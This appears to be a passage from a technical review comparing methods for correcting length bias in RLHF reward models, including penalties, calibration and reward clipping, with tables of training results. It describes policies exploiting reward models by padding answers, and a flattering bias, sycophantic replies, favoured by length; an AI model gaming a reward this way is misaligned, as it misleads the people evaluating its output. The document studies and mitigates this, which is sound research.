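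Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty hurts performance on questions with short answers because it discourages hedging, which takes up tokens and which reward models already score poorly. Fein and colleagues' tests support the claim that reward models score hedging poorly. When they began a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the Skywork Llama model ranked it above a wrong answer less often, by an average of 27 percentage points. Discouraging hedging explains the rise in confidence better than the loss of accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not test directly whether training had made the policy depend more on confidence, and they used only one policy, one reward model and one training dataset.

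They call the result "bias substitution" because a different unwanted trait grew as length fell, and they reserve "overcorrection" for a loss of quality without such a shift. The choice of term makes no practical difference to someone setting α. Answers became a sixth shorter, and factual accuracy fell by 15 points.

A penalty could also encourage flattery, though in these runs it did not significantly affect how often the model changed its answers under pushback. In a separate test, Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers had been judged at fault by other users. Responses that took the writer's side were 125 characters shorter on average, so a penalty of 0.001 per character would give them an advantage of about 0.12 points.

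### The best length for checkable answers

With verifiable rewards, researchers can measure how much each penalty strength reduces accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) varied the strength of several length controls across three small models, four math benchmarks and two coding benchmarks. In many of these settings, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then leveled off or fell.

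One of the penalties adapts to the problem. If p is the share of sampled answers that are correct and G is the number of samples, the reward is

r − α · L · max(p, 1/G).

With 16 samples per problem, a problem the model always solves gets the full penalty, and one it solves only once gets a sixteenth of it. The best policy trained from Qwen3-4B-Base with this penalty scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per response, compared with 19.5% and more than 12,000 tokens without a penalty.

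On AIME 2025, however, the same model's accuracy kept rising with length, from 13.3% to 21.5% at the longest setting, so a penalty that helped on the previous year's problems over-corrected on these. For another model, Qwen3-1.7B, training without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalized version.

The paper also found that each model's most common answer to a problem was wrong more often at short lengths, where individual answers were scattered. At long lengths, the most common answer kept improving, even where the accuracy of individual answers had stalled because more of them differed from the most common one. A majority vote could recover some of the accuracy lost to overlong reasoning, but it would help less with a model that has learned to stop too early.

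Strongly penalized policies still did worse when every run got the same 576 GPU-hours, even though their shorter responses allowed more training steps. Too little training therefore doesn't explain their worse results. The position of the peak isn't direct evidence about chat, where no automatic check shows when an answer has become too short.

### Floors and partial corrections

A plain penalty rewards every token removed, all the way down to an empty answer. A two-sided penalty stops this by also lowering the reward of answers that are too short. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes writing a target such as 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 tokens into the prompt and subtracting

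α · |target − L|.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues used a penalty of this kind with α = 0.0003, so a reply 1,000 tokens above or below the target receives a penalty of 0.3. Wang and colleagues' tolerance band, described earlier, allows some deviation from the target and penalizes short replies more steeply than long ones.

Models trained to follow a token target may use all of it even when a shorter answer would do. *Thinking Fast and Right* compared two released models trained this way, one with a two-sided penalty and one with a penalty only for exceeding the target. Both were mostly less accurate for their length than checkpoints from a run with a plain length penalty. Those checkpoints came from different points in training, so matching their results requires stopping the plain-penalty run before it collapses.

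*Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025), which trained models that take images and text, provides better evidence for guarding against short answers. Without a length term, reinforcement learning made responses shorter than the SFT model's and often incomplete. Adding a length-based penalty to wrong answers, to encourage fuller responses, counteracted the shortening while the accuracy reward kept improving. A policy can therefore become terse even without a penalty on long answers, so a minimum length may be useful in those runs too.

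Another safeguard is to apply only part of the correction, by setting γ below 1 or α below the value that removes the correlation. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, halving the penalty reduced the drop on TriviaQA from 15 points to 4. But with GRPO, lowering α has no effect in groups where every answer is correct, because normalization cancels the change.

Fein and colleagues tested partial strength more systematically, though on a bias toward confident wording. They removed the confidence direction from each reward model's internal state at different strengths, then measured how well the model's preferred confidence level tracked whether its chosen answer was right:

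| Reward model | No correction | Half | Full | 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Allen Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Full strength was best for one of these models and harmful for the other two. Using 1.5 times that strength destroyed nearly all the useful signal in all three. If length corrections behave similarly, half strength is a safer starting point than full strength, but each reward model still needs its own test.

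### Switching the penalty off

*Thinking Fast and Right* provides the clearest evidence for turning a penalty off. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus α per token. The adaptive version started with α = 0.001, at which an empty response outscores any correct answer longer than 1,000 tokens. It then updated α after each step:

α ← max(0, α + η · (accuracy − 0.62)).

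The 0.62 was the model's accuracy on the first training batch, and η was 0.001. If accuracy is 10 points too low, α falls by 0.0001 per step and reaches zero from its starting value in ten steps.

In the comparison run with a fixed α, accuracy and length dropped sharply after about 100 steps. In the adaptive run, α had fallen to zero by around that point and stayed near zero. Average response length fell from about 5,000 tokens and settled between 1,500 and 2,000, with no collapse through step 420. Across the test sets, responses were less than half as long as the original model's, and accuracy was less than 4 points lower.

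With the adjustment rate η ten times smaller, α fell too slowly to keep the run from collapsing. With η ten times larger, α jumped around but kept returning to zero, which prevented a collapse.

The risk can be greatest early in training, before the model has learned the task. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) therefore keeps α at zero until accuracy on a group of training problems reaches a threshold, then raises it as accuracy improves. *AALC* (2025) phases in its length reward smoothly as validation accuracy approaches a target.

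Switching off the length penalty may work less well when the reward model is biased toward length. Such a model rewards padding again once the penalty is gone, whereas a correctness reward gives the policy little incentive to pad. With a biased reward model, lowering α to the estimated bias is probably safer than lowering it to zero.

### Checking prompts that need long answers

None of these safeguards helps much if the evaluation can't detect over-correction. In Lamparth and colleagues' runs, MMLU accuracy held steady while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. MMLU answers are single letters, so the benchmark can't measure what a policy leaves out of a written answer. A test set should include both free-form questions with known answers and prompts that call for detail.

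Evaluations should report results on length-sensitive prompts separately. Bu and colleagues' balanced-data policy lost 45% of all its comparisons but 56% of those on length-sensitive prompts. A developer can also test the reward score before training by adapting Fein and colleagues' method. For each question with a known answer, the developer pairs a short wrong answer with a long correct one, then counts how often the length correction changes which one scores higher.

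Tracking quality alone may not be enough. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing reward bias and found that five showed true quality falling in at least one setting. None had measured whether the trained policy became more confident, the side effect that Lamparth and colleagues saw in their own runs. They recommend reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness.

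## How the corrections compare in training runs

Testing one length correction against no correction can show that it helps, but not that it is the best choice. A fair comparison between corrections needs the same starting model, reward model and judge. Each correction also needs to be tested at several strengths, because a badly chosen α can make a good method perform poorly. Few experiments come close to meeting these conditions, and most of them date from 2023 and 2024.

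### One setting per correction

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with PPO on three datasets, changing one part of the training setup at a time. Two of the changes were length corrections described earlier: the penalty scaled by the spread of rewards and the replacement of overlong outputs with others from the batch. The other two had no length term. One raised β from 0.04 to 0.12, and the other, reward scaling, replaced r with (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are moving averages of the mean and standard deviation of each batch's scores.

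The table gives win rates against normal PPO, with average length in tokens in parentheses. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no PPO | 42% (100) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| Normal PPO | 50% (230) | 50% (257) | 50% (94) |
| Reward scaling | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 44% (72) |
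| β = 0.12 | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Omitting long outputs | 48% (127) | failed | failed |

Four of the six runs with a length correction failed, while all six without one succeeded. The eight successful runs all had win rates significantly below 50%, except reward scaling and omission on WebGPT.

Answers ended up longer than the SFT model's in every successful run. On RLCD, the penalty was harsh: N was 50 tokens, so a 72-token answer lost 0.44σ relative to a 50-token one. But average length still rose from 59 tokens to 72. Raising β on the same dataset didn't shorten answers compared with normal PPO.

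Reward scaling, a higher KL coefficient (β) and omission are very different changes, but on WebGPT they all produced answers of 120 to 128 tokens and win rates of 45% to 49%. With 500 prompts per comparison, those win rates are too close to rank the methods. It is a little surprising that reward scaling shortened answers so much, since it doesn't measure length. Dividing scores by σ acts like multiplying β by σ, so scaling may have been another way of changing β.

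All eight successful runs ended with lower reward scores than normal PPO. Because the scores include the length bias, this doesn't prove the answers were worse. But Singhal and colleagues also found that length dominated the reward gains in much the same way whichever change they made. The policies mostly gained less reward, and what they gained still came largely from length.

The best results came from changing the reward model's training data. On Stack, training the reward model on length-balanced pairs led to answers of 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model, and a 57% win rate against normal PPO. The same change failed on WebGPT and had only a 44% win rate on RLCD, so it wasn't dependable either.

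This design gives one data point per method, so it is hard to tell whether a method is poor or just had a poor setting. Other values of N and other forms of the penalty produced similar patterns or failures. The table is good evidence that these corrections were fragile with 2023 reward models, but weak evidence about which one is best.

### Comparing with the length-only reward

These win rates are against normal PPO, a stronger baseline than the SFT model used for the length-only reward, so the two sets of win rates are not directly comparable.

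The Bradley-Terry formula allows a rough conversion by turning each win rate p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can be added across a chain of comparisons. On RLCD, for example, the penalized policy's 44% win rate against normal PPO is −0.24 in log-odds, and normal PPO's 63% against the SFT model is 0.53. The sum is 0.29, which corresponds to a win rate of about 57% for the penalized policy against the SFT model.

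| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal PPO (measured) | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length-only reward (measured) | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Reward scaling (converted) | 57% | 54% | 54% |
| Length penalty (converted) | failed | failed | 57% |
| β = 0.12 (converted) | 53% | 53% | 56% |
| Omitting long outputs (converted) | 56% | failed | failed |

The conversion assumes that one quality scale explains all the judges' choices, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, no corrected policy clearly beats the one trained on length alone.

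WebGPT offers the fairest comparison because the output lengths are similar, at 118 tokens for the length-only policy and 120 to 128 for the corrected ones. Training on the learned reward did no better there than training on a token count. Correcting for length adds no new information to a reward model, and this one had learned little besides length.

On RLCD, the penalized policy's answers were shorter than the length-only policy's (72 tokens versus 98), so a judge's bias toward longer answers could explain some of the gap.

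### Comparing policies at equal length

To avoid comparing methods at only one setting each, *ODIN* (2024) trained many policies with different settings and plotted their judged quality against average length. A method is better if its policies score higher at the same length.

The starting model was Vicuna-7B, and the reward model learned from about 22,000 human preference pairs. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 300 prompts with the starting model's, judging every pair in both orders. The paper reports a win score:

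50 + 100 · (wins − losses)/number of prompts.

A policy that wins 40% of comparisons, loses 30% and ties the rest has a win score of 60. Its win rate would be 55% if ties counted as half, so win scores and win rates aren't interchangeable.

The PPO search covered three learning rates, three limits on how far a token's probability can move, four values of β, three reward-clipping settings and three sample batch sizes. The full grid has 324 combinations, but the researchers did not finish every run at the lowest β. They evaluated up to three checkpoints from each run. They also tested ReMax, a simpler algorithm that replaces PPO's value function with the score of the policy's answer when it always picks the most probable next token.

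Reward clipping limits the reward r to the range from −c to c. With c = 2, answers that score 2 and 5 earn the same reward, so a policy can't gain by padding an answer that already scores 2. Some values of c raised win scores when answers were about as long as the starting model's. With ReMax, c = 1 was too strict and held back learning. The right c also depends on the scale and zero point of the reward model's scores.

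The constant length penalty, r − αL, improved the trade-off for both PPO and ReMax. The PPO runs used four values of α from 0.00005 to 0.001 per token, and the ReMax runs used six from 0.000001 to 0.001.

The effects of the settings also depended on one another. Without reward clipping, raising β kept answers short but lowered the win score. With clipping, changing β made little difference. A tighter limit on probability changes raised the best win scores by about 2.5 points without clipping, but with clipping, the tightest and loosest limits both beat the one in between. These interactions make it difficult to tune one setting at a time, and the researchers found no simple rule for choosing the settings.

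The paper's new reward model did better than any of this tuning. It learns separate scores for length and quality, and only the quality score is used in training. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more (the starting model's answers averaged 220), its policies had higher win scores than the best policies trained on the ordinary reward model, even though the runs with the ordinary model used more compute and included some with clipping and penalties.

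The new reward model outperformed the length penalty in a direct comparison, even though the penalty had more runs. The extra runs should have favored the penalty, because the best of many noisy results tends to be higher than the best of a few.

Eight college students also compared policies trained on the new reward model with penalized policies of similar length, at about 220, 238 and 265 tokens. They preferred the new reward model's policies at all three lengths, and the margin grew with length. Each comparison used 60 prompts, and the students were instructed to value brevity.

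The team that designed the reward model produced all of these results, using one starting model and one preference dataset. Later tests by other teams have been less favorable. Bu and colleagues found that this type of reward model lost more often than it won on prompts that call for detail. In the DPO tests in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, the length-controlled win rates for this type of reward model and for a length penalty were both within 0.9 points of the ordinary reward model's.

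### Changing only the labels

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* compared raw, penalized and calibrated scores in DPO. It used about 60,000 prompts, each with five answers sampled in advance from the model to be trained. A reward model scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a preference pair. The prompts, answers and training settings stayed the same, so for each model only the choice of pairs varied.

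The DPO runs used two language models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and two reward models, GRM and FsfairX. With Llama and GRM, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 23.9% before DPO. After DPO, it was 41.0% with raw scores, 48.4% with a penalty of 0.001 per character, and 50.5% with calibrated scores. With Gemma and FsfairX, the corresponding figures were 47.0%, 62.8%, 67.5% and 69.5%. These win rates are against answers from a version of GPT-4, so they can't be compared with the PPO figures above.

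The researchers also varied the calibration strength γ. The table gives length-controlled win rates, with average length in characters in parentheses.

| γ | Llama, FsfairX | Llama, GRM | Gemma, FsfairX | Gemma, GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw scores) | 41.8% (2,404) | 41.0% (2,438) | 62.8% (2,365) | 63.2% (2,106) |
| 0.2 | 42.6% (2,365) | 43.5% (2,375) | 64.0% (2,321) | 67.2% (2,117) |
| 0.4 | 46.4% (2,340) | 46.4% (2,303) | 62.7% (2,570) | 67.0% (1,939) |
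| 0.6 | 48.1% (2,194) | 49.8% (2,194) | 67.6% (2,028) | 67.3% (1,860) |
| 0.8 | 50.3% (2,028) | 49.6% (1,986) | 68.9% (1,725) | 68.3% (1,638) |
| 1 | 51.4% (1,867) | 50.5% (1,858) | 69.5% (1,798) | 70.5% (1,780) |

Full calibration was the best setting for all four pairs of models, raising the win rate by 7 to 10 points and shortening answers by 15% to 24% compared with raw scores. The sweep stopped at γ = 1, so it doesn't show where over-correction would begin. Single runs are also noisy, and one Gemma run at γ = 0.4 produced the longest answers in the table.

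Calibration's lead over the fixed penalty is small. The penalty gave about 70% to 80% of the improvement, and the remaining 2 points are close to the sampling error for AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The lead shrinks further at nearly equal length. With Llama and GRM, the penalized policy averaged 1,996 characters and had a 48.4% win rate, while the calibrated policy at γ = 0.8 averaged 1,986 characters and had a 49.6% win rate. Calibration's practical advantage is that it sets its own scale, whereas a penalty of 0.001 per character happened to suit these two reward models.

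DPO also reduced the models' general ability somewhat, and both corrections made the drop smaller. For Llama with GRM, the average score on eight academic benchmarks fell from 62.7 before DPO to 60.9 with raw scores, but only to 62.1 with the penalty and 61.8 with calibration.

The win rates are already adjusted for length, so they are weaker evidence of better quality than they appear to be. In the similar DPO runs described earlier, from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, raw win rates usually fell even though length-controlled win rates rose.

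The largest limitation is that training was offline. The reward model scored a fixed set of answers once, and the researchers fitted the length curve to those same answers. The policy never received a score for anything it wrote during training, so it had no chance to find answers whose corrected scores were too high. In PPO or GRPO, it gets that chance at every step. These results support calibration as a way to label preference pairs, but they don't show that calibrated scores would remain reliable in online reinforcement learning.

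### Newer comparisons

No published experiment appears to compare a penalty, length normalization, discarding and calibration in the same training setup. Some work from 2026 compares two or three methods.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths for 800 steps with each of three length controls. One scored any answer over a fixed limit as wrong. The other two were Arora and Zanette's relative penalty and GR3, both described earlier. The table gives accuracy, with average tokens in parentheses.

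| Training | AIME 2024 (harder) | MATH-500 (easier) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no length control | 41.0% (12,885) | 87.2% (5,788) |
| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5% (3,419) | 86.5% (1,438) |
| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8% (6,684) | 87.6% (2,918) |
| Relative penalty, α = 0.01 | 41.4% (9,544) | 76.0% (1,349) |
| Relative penalty, α = 0.2 | 41.3% (10,412) | 60.5% (1,265) |
| GR3 | 44.0% (8,760) | 88.7% (2,405) |

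The fixed limit and the relative penalty lowered accuracy on different tests, which an average over both would have hidden. The limit lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points on the harder test, where good solutions are long, and barely changed it on the easier one. The relative penalty did not reduce accuracy on the harder test but reduced it substantially on the easier one. On MATH-500, the model trained with the 4,000-token limit scored 10 points higher than the one trained with the weaker relative penalty, with responses of nearly the same length.

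These runs were less favorable to the relative penalty than the original experiments. *DLER* got much better results from a fixed limit after changing the rest of the training algorithm. GR3's chat runs didn't include discarding or calibration.

The only informative online test of calibration is in the maths runs by Li and colleagues described earlier. They also ran PPO on correct-answer labels, with the same starting policy, prompts and settings. Policies trained on the calibrated score were at first better than those trained on the labels, but they later lost the gain. The pass-or-fail version matched PPO trained on the labels.

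The ranking therefore depended on when training stopped. The calibrated score produced the best checkpoint, but the labels produced a better final one. The experiment did not include runs that used a penalty or discarding.

Lamparth and colleagues trained policies with a penalty but tested calibration only by best-of-64 selection. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compared several length controls at many strengths, but only with verifiable rewards. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* has the strongest recent comparison that uses a preference reward model, because it ran each method with three random seeds. All of its methods reward brevity in some form, so it also leaves out discarding and calibration.

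The gap exists partly because PPO takes a lot of compute. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* left it out for that reason and because it is sensitive to settings. But the missing experiment would still be feasible. Testing four corrections at five strengths, with three seeds each, would take 60 runs. A PPO run in *ODIN* took about 11 hours on eight GPUs, so 60 would need roughly 5,300 GPU-hours, not counting the work of judging the answers.

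For now, the results for each correction have to come from separate experiments, so only rows from the same setting in the table below are comparable. The table omits dividing a reward model's score by length because nobody appears to have published a training run that tests it.

| Correction | Setting | Effect on length | Effect on quality | Tuning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty scaled by reward spread | PPO, three datasets (Singhal and colleagues) | 23% shorter than normal PPO on RLCD | 44% win rate against normal PPO; failed on two datasets | N, though other values gave similar patterns |
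| Constant penalty | PPO and ReMax (*ODIN*) | Depends on α | Higher win score at equal length | α, together with β and other settings |
| Constant penalty | DPO pairs, two model pairings (*Post-hoc Reward Calibration*) | 18% and 37% shorter than with raw scores | Length-controlled win rate up 7 and 5 points | α, which depends on the reward model's scale |
| Multiplied penalty (GR3) | GRPO, chat (*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*) | 42% to 57% shorter than plain GRPO | Equal or better | α, chosen in a short trial |
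| Dividing the log-probability by length | SimPO and DPO (Meng and colleagues) | Shorter in three of four SimPO comparisons | Helped SimPO each time; helped one DPO model and hurt the other | β, which has to be larger |
| Replacing overlong outputs | PPO, three datasets (Singhal and colleagues) | 45% shorter than normal PPO on WebGPT | 48% win rate against normal PPO; failed on two datasets | Length threshold |
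| Scoring overlong answers as wrong | GRPO, maths (*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*) | 48% to 75% shorter than plain GRPO | 6 to 9 points lower on hard problems; steady on easier ones | Length limit |
| Calibration | DPO pairs, four model pairings (*Post-hoc Reward Calibration*) | 15% to 24% shorter than with raw scores | Length-controlled win rate up 7 to 10 points | Little; γ = 1 was best of those tried |
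| Calibration | PPO, maths, no KL term (Li and colleagues) | 34% longer than the starting policy at full strength | Accuracy rose, then fell below its starting level | Correction strength; a pass or fail threshold kept training stable |
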